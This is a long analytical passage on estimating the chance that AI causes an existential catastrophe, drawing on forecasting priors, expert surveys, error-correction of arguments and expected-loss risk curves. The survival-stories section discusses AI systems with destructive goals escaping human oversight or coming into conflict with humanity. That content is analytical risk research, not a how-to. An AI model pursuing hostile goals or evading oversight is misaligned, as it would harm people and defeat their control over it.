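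Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect to agree that AGI is close until it is very late. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. 75% of people sitting alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable, and that no event will make reacting to AGI acceptable in the same way. He also expects every sign of AGI to be arguable, since even inventors misjudge their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi thought there was a 90% chance that a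 chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

*Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a reply by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, questions whether alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes and points out that groups respond to many dangers that have no alarm. Recent events give her some support, since people responded to the danger from AI without waiting for an agreed signal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, a senior colleague backed him, and the danger became headline news.

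Grace's objection is mostly about how people react, so even if it is correct, Yudkowsky could still be right that the evidence will be ambiguous. A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers suggests that he is. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said in October 2026 that AGI already exists, while 3.9% said it never will. Cybernews defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Even so, if a fifth of researchers think AGI has arrived and most of the others disagree, the signs of its approach will probably be ambiguous.

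If the signs look much the same whether AGI is near or far, a person who started at 20% stays near 20%, and a person who started at 0.1% stays near 0.1%. Yudkowsky's argument shows that missing evidence doesn't justify a low probability, but it gives no reason to start with a high one.

### What a record of failure implies

A sceptic might prefer to base the prior on history. AI became a named field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 70 years of work have not produced AGI on the demanding definition. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This formula follows from Bayes' theorem if every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

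With no success in 70 years, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

which leaves 10/81, or 12%, for AGI within ten years. Seventy years of failure, taken alone, are therefore compatible with a chance of about one in eight.

That figure depends heavily on when the trials began. Counting from Samuel Butler's warning in 1863 gives about 6%, and counting from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the deep-learning boom, gives 40%. The equal-chances assumption also poorly describes what anyone should have believed at Dartmouth, because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten.

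Tom Davidson repaired the rule in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He replaces the 50% for the first year with a lower figure, f, which he takes from the records of comparable efforts, such as ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years becomes

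m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson considers values between 1/50 and 1/1,000 reasonable and favours something near 1/300. The start date then hardly matters, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising for a goal that was always going to be hard:

| Trials begin | Years of failure by 2026 | Next ten years, Laplace | Next ten years, f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
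| 1863 | 163 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40.0% | 3.1% |

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, though. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and they have far more computing power, so a year of research now represents more effort. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in total research to date, or by growth in computing power. These versions give higher figures, and after weighing them together he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

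He meant this as a starting point. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, so it would have given the same answer if every model since 2021 had been disappointing. People can also disagree about which past efforts resemble the search for AGI. The method is useful here because it fully counts the long record of failure that sceptics emphasise and still produces a probability of a few per cent per decade.

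### One per cent within a decade

One argument for taking AI safety seriously depends on only a low probability of superintelligence. Its defenders say that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within ten years, or 5% according to some. Critics answer that it might arrive in any of a great many future decades, so the probability for any particular decade starts far below 1%, and only evidence can raise it. They see no such evidence, because language models lack abilities that AGI would need, such as working out what they don't know and setting out to learn it.

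The critics' prior is lower than it may sound. A probability spread evenly over future decades drops below 1% per decade only if it covers more than a thousand years, or if a large share of it goes to "never". Someone who spreads a 25% chance of superintelligence evenly over the next century assigns 2.5% to each decade. If she thinks the next decade is five times less likely than average, she still assigns it 0.5%. Davidson's most pessimistic setting gives 0.9% for AGI.

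Defenders of the 1% figure also argue that superintelligence is more likely to follow a period of rapid and surprising progress than to arrive in a quiet one. Critics point to the 1840s, when Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer and Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea were already discussing what such machines might be able to think. Progress must have looked fast to them, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was not finished until 1945. This example is a good warning against extrapolating from a field's early successes. But a 1% forecast in 1843 would have been compatible with a century of waiting, since it implies a 99% chance of failure. For the same reason, such a forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong, and critics are right to find that unsatisfying.

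The disagreement about evidence is deeper. To move someone from 0.1% to 1%, the evidence must be about ten times more likely if superintelligence is a decade away than if it isn't. A critic who thinks present methods are irrelevant to superintelligence will put that ratio at about one and stay at 0.1%, while a defender may see a ratio of ten or more in the same charts. For AGI, at least, the defenders have the better case. Putting the chance of AGI within ten years far below 1% requires near-certainty that present methods contribute almost nothing. AAAI's respondents made a much more modest claim, that scaling was unlikely to be enough. The case for a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years is weaker, because it requires both an early AGI and a quick step beyond it.

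### How the horizon changes the answer

If an event has a constant annual chance p, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. An annual chance of 0.5% gives 2.5% over five years, 5% over ten, 12% over 25 and 39% over a century. Someone who says that AGI is "unlikely in the foreseeable future" may therefore be right about the next 25 years, even if a child born today has a substantial chance of seeing it. At the same annual rate, the chance of AGI within the 25 years that Oren Etzioni regarded as foreseeable would be about one in eight.

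The annual chance needn't be constant. Under Laplace's rule it falls a little with every failure, while growth in spending and research raises it. If it is rising, the next few years look safer than the years just after them.

Small errors in stating the time horizon can also change a forecast a great deal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction "within the next decade". In the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article, the period is "this decade", which ends in about four years. At a constant annual risk, a 10% chance over ten years is only about a 4% chance over four.

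### What forecasters expect

The most careful recent forecast of AGI comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of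 2047.

Multiplying the expert figures gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. A 20% chance spread evenly over the 13 years to 2039 is about 1.7% a year, or 16% over ten years, twice Davidson's central estimate for 2036.

The panel was forecasting its own future opinion, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that the wording didn't clearly separate what panelists would say from what would happen. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences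 between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel seems to underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of just over three hours with 80% success. If that length kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours in under six months. This suggests that the panel's AGI date is also too late, though not necessarily by a similar amount, because professional work includes more than software tasks.

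AI Impacts surveyed a wider group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of its survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, at 50% by 2042. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

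When AI Impacts instead asked for the date by which machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than humans could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but 2042 and 2098 are 56 years apart. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the same pattern in earlier rounds. The date someone quotes therefore depends mostly on which question they choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasting, adds that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. On the other hand, researchers at the leading companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of them.

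The Cybernews poll is much smaller, but it helps estimate how long it might take to find a missing idea, which capability measurements left open. In the poll, 66% said AGI was already here or expected it within five years, while 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Because those shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, so they didn't treat the need for a breakthrough as a reason to think AGI is far away.

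### From AGI to catastrophe

Besides the probability of AGI, the calculation needs P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, which surveys measure badly. AI Impacts asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

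The question has no date and doesn't assume that AGI arrives, so each answer should already include the respondent's doubts about AGI. Multiplying the answer by the probability of AGI would count those doubts twice, while dividing by the probability that AGI ever arrives removes them. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and catastrophe a 10% chance overall, and expects catastrophe only from AGI, then P(C | A) is 10/80, or 12.5%. Multiplying that by the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 gives a 2.5% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe, then or later. A sceptic who has lowered her estimate of AGI within ten years to 10% gets about 1.3%, and one who has lowered it to 2.7% gets about 0.3%.

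Other published figures are harder to use in this calculation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. But either a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and both are far short of extinction. The experts were also mostly people who work on AI risk. The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), records at least two years of such work for 269 of them.

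Individual researchers' numbers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure comes from a series of video interviews, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that members of safety teams are overrepresented in it. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which raises the separate question of whether such numbers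 deserve any trust.

Answers depend as much on who is asked as on what they know. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from one by AI Impacts. By contrast, 42% of the 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% of the same group said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of dangers from narrower systems, while others may have thought the subject worth a specialist's time but not their own.

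An older tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute shows where most of the disagreement lies. In 2022, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups were much closer on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The dozen or so experts who answered gave about 85%, and the superforecasters gave about 75%. Doubts about the arrival of AGI can therefore explain very little of the roughly eightfold gap in extinction estimates. Nearly all of it comes from P(C | A), which a lack of progress toward AGI doesn't affect. Arguments about what AGI would do once it existed, such as Calo's claim that a machine would have no wish to rule anybody, support a very small probability of catastrophe better than a lack of progress does.

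## Allow for the argument being wrong

Suppose a sceptic concludes from the lack of evidence for progress toward general intelligence that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is the chance if her reasoning is sound. She can't be certain it is, and if it contains a serious mistake, the chance could be much higher.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let C now stand for an existential catastrophe that AI causes by any route, and S for the argument being sound. Then

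P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S).

The sceptic's 1 in 10,000 is only P(C | S). Say she is 95% confident in her reasoning, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it failed. Her overall probability is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095,

or about 0.11%, eleven times the figure she started with. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% chance that she has made a mistake. She could refine her argument until it gave one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, and the total would still be 0.10%.

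The correction matters mainly for extreme estimates. With the same 95% and 2%, a stated risk of 10% becomes 9.6%. The correction also lowers very high estimates, so Roman Yampolskiy's 99% would fall to 94%. It applies only to a number taken directly from an argument. A forecaster who has already adjusted her estimate to allow for her own mistakes would count them twice if she also used the formula.

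Ord and colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often careful work is wrong. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that range is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. A forecast about AGI has had much less testing than a typical biomedical result, so assuming only a 5% chance of a serious flaw favours the sceptic.

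### Disasters that physicists ruled out

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that at any temperature the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. But they called for further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

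Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been calculated to be above about three in a million, according to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. (Bethe later denied there had been any chance at all.) The possibility of a flawed argument makes that standard very hard to meet. If the calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3%. Scientists from the same laboratory made an error of this kind in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield four to eight megatons and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory but had left out of their model a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

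There was a similar worry in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. Some physicists had speculated that its collisions could create "strangelets", clumps of an unusual kind of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions all over the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them. Arnon Dar and colleagues used this to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times Dar's upper bound on the risk.

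In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent criticised how people used such bounds. Over ten years of operation, Dar's limit comes to 2 in 100 million. With six billion people on Earth, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought commentators were wrong to treat the limit as enough reassurance by itself. The true risk could be far below the limit, and Brookhaven's reviewers relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking a disaster impossible. Kent also found mistakes in how different versions of the safety papers stated their probabilities.

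After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a deeper flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, so the corrected argument was more reassuring than Dar's original. A flaw in an argument leaves its conclusion unsupported, but the conclusion may still be true.

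For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, the main worry was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have been planting similar black holes in the Earth for billions of years, without harm.
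- If it were both stable and neutral, it would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a low overall probability, because the chance of an error somewhere in the physics is far larger.

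Ord and colleagues praised the three-part argument but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because there would probably have been no disaster even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

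### Where the sceptic's reasoning can fail

Ord and colleagues sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The sceptic's arithmetic is short, so she needn't worry much about calculation, but her theory is less secure. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was about a hundred times too low, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat underground. A sceptic could be wrong in the same way about what general intelligence requires. She might be right that present methods will stall and still be surprised by AGI if somebody finds another route, as Leo Szilard did with atomic energy.

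An error in the model would mean that she had left out some way for a catastrophe to happen. The rule that a catastrophe can't be more likely than AGI covers only catastrophes that AGI causes. The full sum, with A standing for the arrival of AGI as before, is

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A).

Suppose the sceptic reached 1 in 10,000 by giving AGI a 1% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If she also gives less capable systems a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and nearly all of it comes from those systems.

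Even critics of the usual case for AI risk accept that less capable systems could be dangerous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject the standard argument that superintelligence threatens humanity, but think that AI without general intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, name misuse by a terrorist group as one of the two most salient routes to extinction. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that a race to build AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before either had built a powerful system, and that fairly weak systems might cause extinction over hundreds of years.

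These scenarios show that the sceptic has overlooked a risk, but not that the risk is large. "Very significant damage" is far less than extinction, and none of these philosophers calculates how likely narrower systems are to cause it. Ryan Calo considered deliberate misuse and saw few ways for it to kill everyone. Still, dismissing existential risk from AI altogether requires an argument about misuse, and a lack of progress toward AGI doesn't provide one.

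Cappelen and colleagues also describe a danger that requires AGI but not superintelligence. If companies put millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, conflict between those systems and people could end in destruction. A sceptic who thinks AGI is possible but superintelligence is not would still have to address this danger.

### Survival stories

Most discussions of AI risk ask how AI could destroy humanity, which lets a sceptic object that each answer is speculative. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask why humanity would survive. They give four possible answers, which they call survival stories:

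- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulties. Progress would have to plateau despite the large amounts of money and talent devoted to it, and a ban would have to hold even though each rival gains by continuing development. Alignment is hard because people and AI systems may compete for resources and control. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, and small risks accumulate over time.

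Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of that by multiplying the chance of no technical plateau by the chance of no ban given no plateau, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is 66%, and at 90% each, it is 1 in 10,000, which is the sceptic's figure. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% too optimistic and put the risk at 5% or more.

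A lack of progress toward AGI supports only the technical plateau. If the sceptic gives the other three stories a 50% chance each, she must be 99.92% sure of a technical plateau to put existential risk at 1 in 10,000. That is very hard to defend for the period to 2100, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance by then. She could rely on alignment and oversight instead, but the current state of AI research, however disappointing, is no evidence that they will work.

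The 5% itself is less secure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes every barrier look weaker than it would over a few decades. They acknowledge that some doubts about current methods may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. The result also depends on the method's starting assumption. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes a decision-maker who assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. If she overlooks one, the estimate comes out too high.

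Leonard Dung makes this objection in a published reply. He describes a future in which many superhuman systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. People might survive in that future even if AI had not plateaued, many of the systems had hostile goals, and nobody could switch them off. Because a list of survival stories can leave out cases like this, it gives an upper limit on the risk. Dung recommends also listing the ways AI could destroy humanity, which gives a lower limit because that list will be incomplete too. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle, but doubt that they have missed enough to make a large difference.

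*Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues never substantiate the claim that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. States also have conflicting goals, and they don't usually destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, and humanity might have nothing with which to deter a superintelligence. They also say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely to succeed. This second reply is a serious one for a sceptic who needs the risk to be as low as 1 in 10,000, because even a moderate chance that alignment fails is too high unless the other stories are nearly certain.

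Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the 6.25% is too low. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. If alignment has failed, half of the possible methods of oversight fail with it, and the risk rises to 9.375%. But the 50% for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed, so this correction applies only to someone who forgot that. Grossi also makes a calculation error, describing the increase as roughly 33% when it is 50%. His more damaging point is that the estimate leaves out unknown survival stories. Adding a fifth category for them, at 50%, halves the risk to 3.1%. If that category contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many stories are missing, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give a number or even a range for the risk.

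### The number nobody knows

The formula for argument error has a similar problem. The sceptic's result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if her reasoning fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what that number should be. With her confidence fixed at 95%, different choices give very different results:

| Chance if her reasoning fails | Overall chance | Multiple of her 1 in 10,000 |
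|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.38% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 2% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 10% | 0.51% | 51 |

Someone can make any scare look serious by choosing a large number for the first column. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the related habit of defending strong claims about the far future by giving them a probability such as 1% without new evidence. As a counterexample, he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and doesn't think 1% would be a more modest starting point. There are countless such claims, most of them incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities.

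Thorstad is right that 2% needs an argument. But his reasoning works best against detailed stories, and "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100" covers many different ones. Many researchers also give it at least some probability, which isn't true of the carols. This doesn't establish 2%, but it means that a number close to zero needs an argument just as much.

The arguments for AI risk may be flawed as well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, and one assumed that an AI would acquire motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such AI would depend on. This is a good reason to doubt a high estimate that rests on those papers. However, the review excluded books, blogs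 and other work without peer review, where much of this debate takes place, and its search ended in September 2024. Even within the papers it covered, finding that many arguments are weak doesn't show that the best one is.

Müller and Cannon raise a more specific objection, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They think the first claim concerns general intelligence like that of humans, while the second concerns only skill at achieving a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and might give up a foolish or cruel one, as people sometimes do. If they are right, the argument is invalid as it stands. A defender can reply that a machine able to revise its goals might not choose ones that are good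 for people, so the danger would be less certain but would remain.

All this bears on what the sceptic should believe if her argument fails, so it could lower her 2% figure, but it doesn't make the argument itself any sounder. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in risk management, where doing nothing is also a choice. Rough estimates can still be made with discipline. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either.

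One way to estimate the risk if her argument is wrong is to ask what she would have believed if she had never come across it. Outside forecasts are a reasonable guide. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and AI experts at about 3%. If she uses these figures for the case where her reasoning fails, her overall estimate of 1 in 10,000 rises about threefold with the superforecasters' figure and sixteenfold with the experts'. The forecasts are imperfect substitutes, since the forecasters had probably given some weight to arguments like hers, but she didn't invent them to get a particular answer.

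She should also require a plausible mechanism for the harm. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Requiring a mechanism rules out most invented scares, but it doesn't rule out AI risk, because people can describe how a capable system with the wrong goals, or in the wrong hands, would do harm, and nobody has described a comparable way for ordinary caution to cause extinction.

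Another approach is to work backwards, as Ord and colleagues did with the LHC. For the sceptic's overall probability to stay below twice her stated figure, the chance of catastrophe if her reasoning fails must be below 0.21%. She can then try to defend that claim directly, and others can say where they disagree. People who argue for a high risk should likewise say how far their estimate would fall if their main argument failed.

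The sceptic can also guard against a mistake in her argument by finding a second one, as Giddings and Mangano did. Suppose that each of two independent arguments would justify a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 by itself, and each has a 5% chance of being flawed. Both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 0.11% to 0.015%. The second argument protects her much less if the two tend to fail together. That could happen if she relied on Calo's claim that machines would have no wish to rule anyone, because someone who has misunderstood how AI develops may also have misunderstood what it would do.

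## Combine probability with impact

After allowing for mistakes in her reasoning, the sceptic puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.11%. Most people would ignore a 0.11% chance of losing their luggage, but few would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. To judge whether she can dismiss the risk, she has to combine its probability with the size of the harm.

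### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of triplets, each with a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do. The risk, R, is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

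A very short list for AI up to 2100 might look like this. The first two probabilities are invented for illustration, and the third is close to the sceptic's corrected figure.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack planned with AI | 5% | 1 million | 5.6% | 50,000 |
| Pandemic engineered with AI | 0.5% | 100 million | 0.6% | 500,000 |
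| Human extinction | 0.1% | 8.2 billion | 0.1% | 8.2 million |

The fourth column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting it against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, which shows how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows.

The last column adds up to an expected loss of 8.75 million deaths, and extinction accounts for 94% of them. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected loss of 8.2 million deaths, while a 10% chance of killing one million has an expected loss of 100,000. Extinction is a hundred times less likely, but its expected loss is 82 times larger. This is the main reason a low likelihood doesn't by itself justify dismissing the risk.

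Engineers often define risk as probability times consequence, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident whenever the two products are equal. They define risk as probability *and* consequence, and want decision-makers to see the whole curve relating the two. When the probabilities are uncertain, they recommend drawing a family of curves. AI risk needs such a family because forecasters disagree about the probabilities. With the 2022 tournament's extinction estimates, the expected loss is about 31 million deaths for superforecasters (0.38%) and about 250 million for AI experts (3%).

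Critics of a US study of nuclear reactor accidents objected that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, which applies to any list of this kind. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a last category, with its own probability, for whatever the analysts have not thought of, much as Grossi did with unknown survival stories. But they deny that an incomplete list is a reason not to build reactors, because any list of what could go wrong without reactors would be incomplete too.

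### What the expected loss leaves out

An average is most useful for events that happen often. A country with thousands of road deaths a year can use one to predict next year's total fairly well. Extinction can happen only once. If it has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 8.2 million lives, but the actual loss would be either zero or 8.2 billion. People can reasonably disagree about whether this gamble is better or worse than a certain loss of 8.2 million lives, and the expected loss can't settle the disagreement because it is the same for both.

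The expected loss also leaves out whether anyone could recover. After a disaster that killed a million people, the survivors could rebuild and change their laws. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction would also end everything people might still achieve. In a count of deaths among people now alive, the last 1% adds no more than any other 1%. Such a count also excludes an inescapable dystopia in which nobody dies, which Toby Ord's definition of existential risk includes.

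Expected loss also doesn't show who would bear the harm. An AI company's investors would share its profits, while people who had never used its products, or whose countries had no say over its conduct, would share the danger. Road users and mountaineers get something in return for much of the risk they take. Someone who thinks consent matters may therefore reject an AI risk even if she accepts another risk with the same expected loss.

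Despite these limits, the expected loss is a useful rough measure of what is at stake. Most of the features it leaves out make extinction worse than the expected number of deaths suggests.

### The UK's risk register

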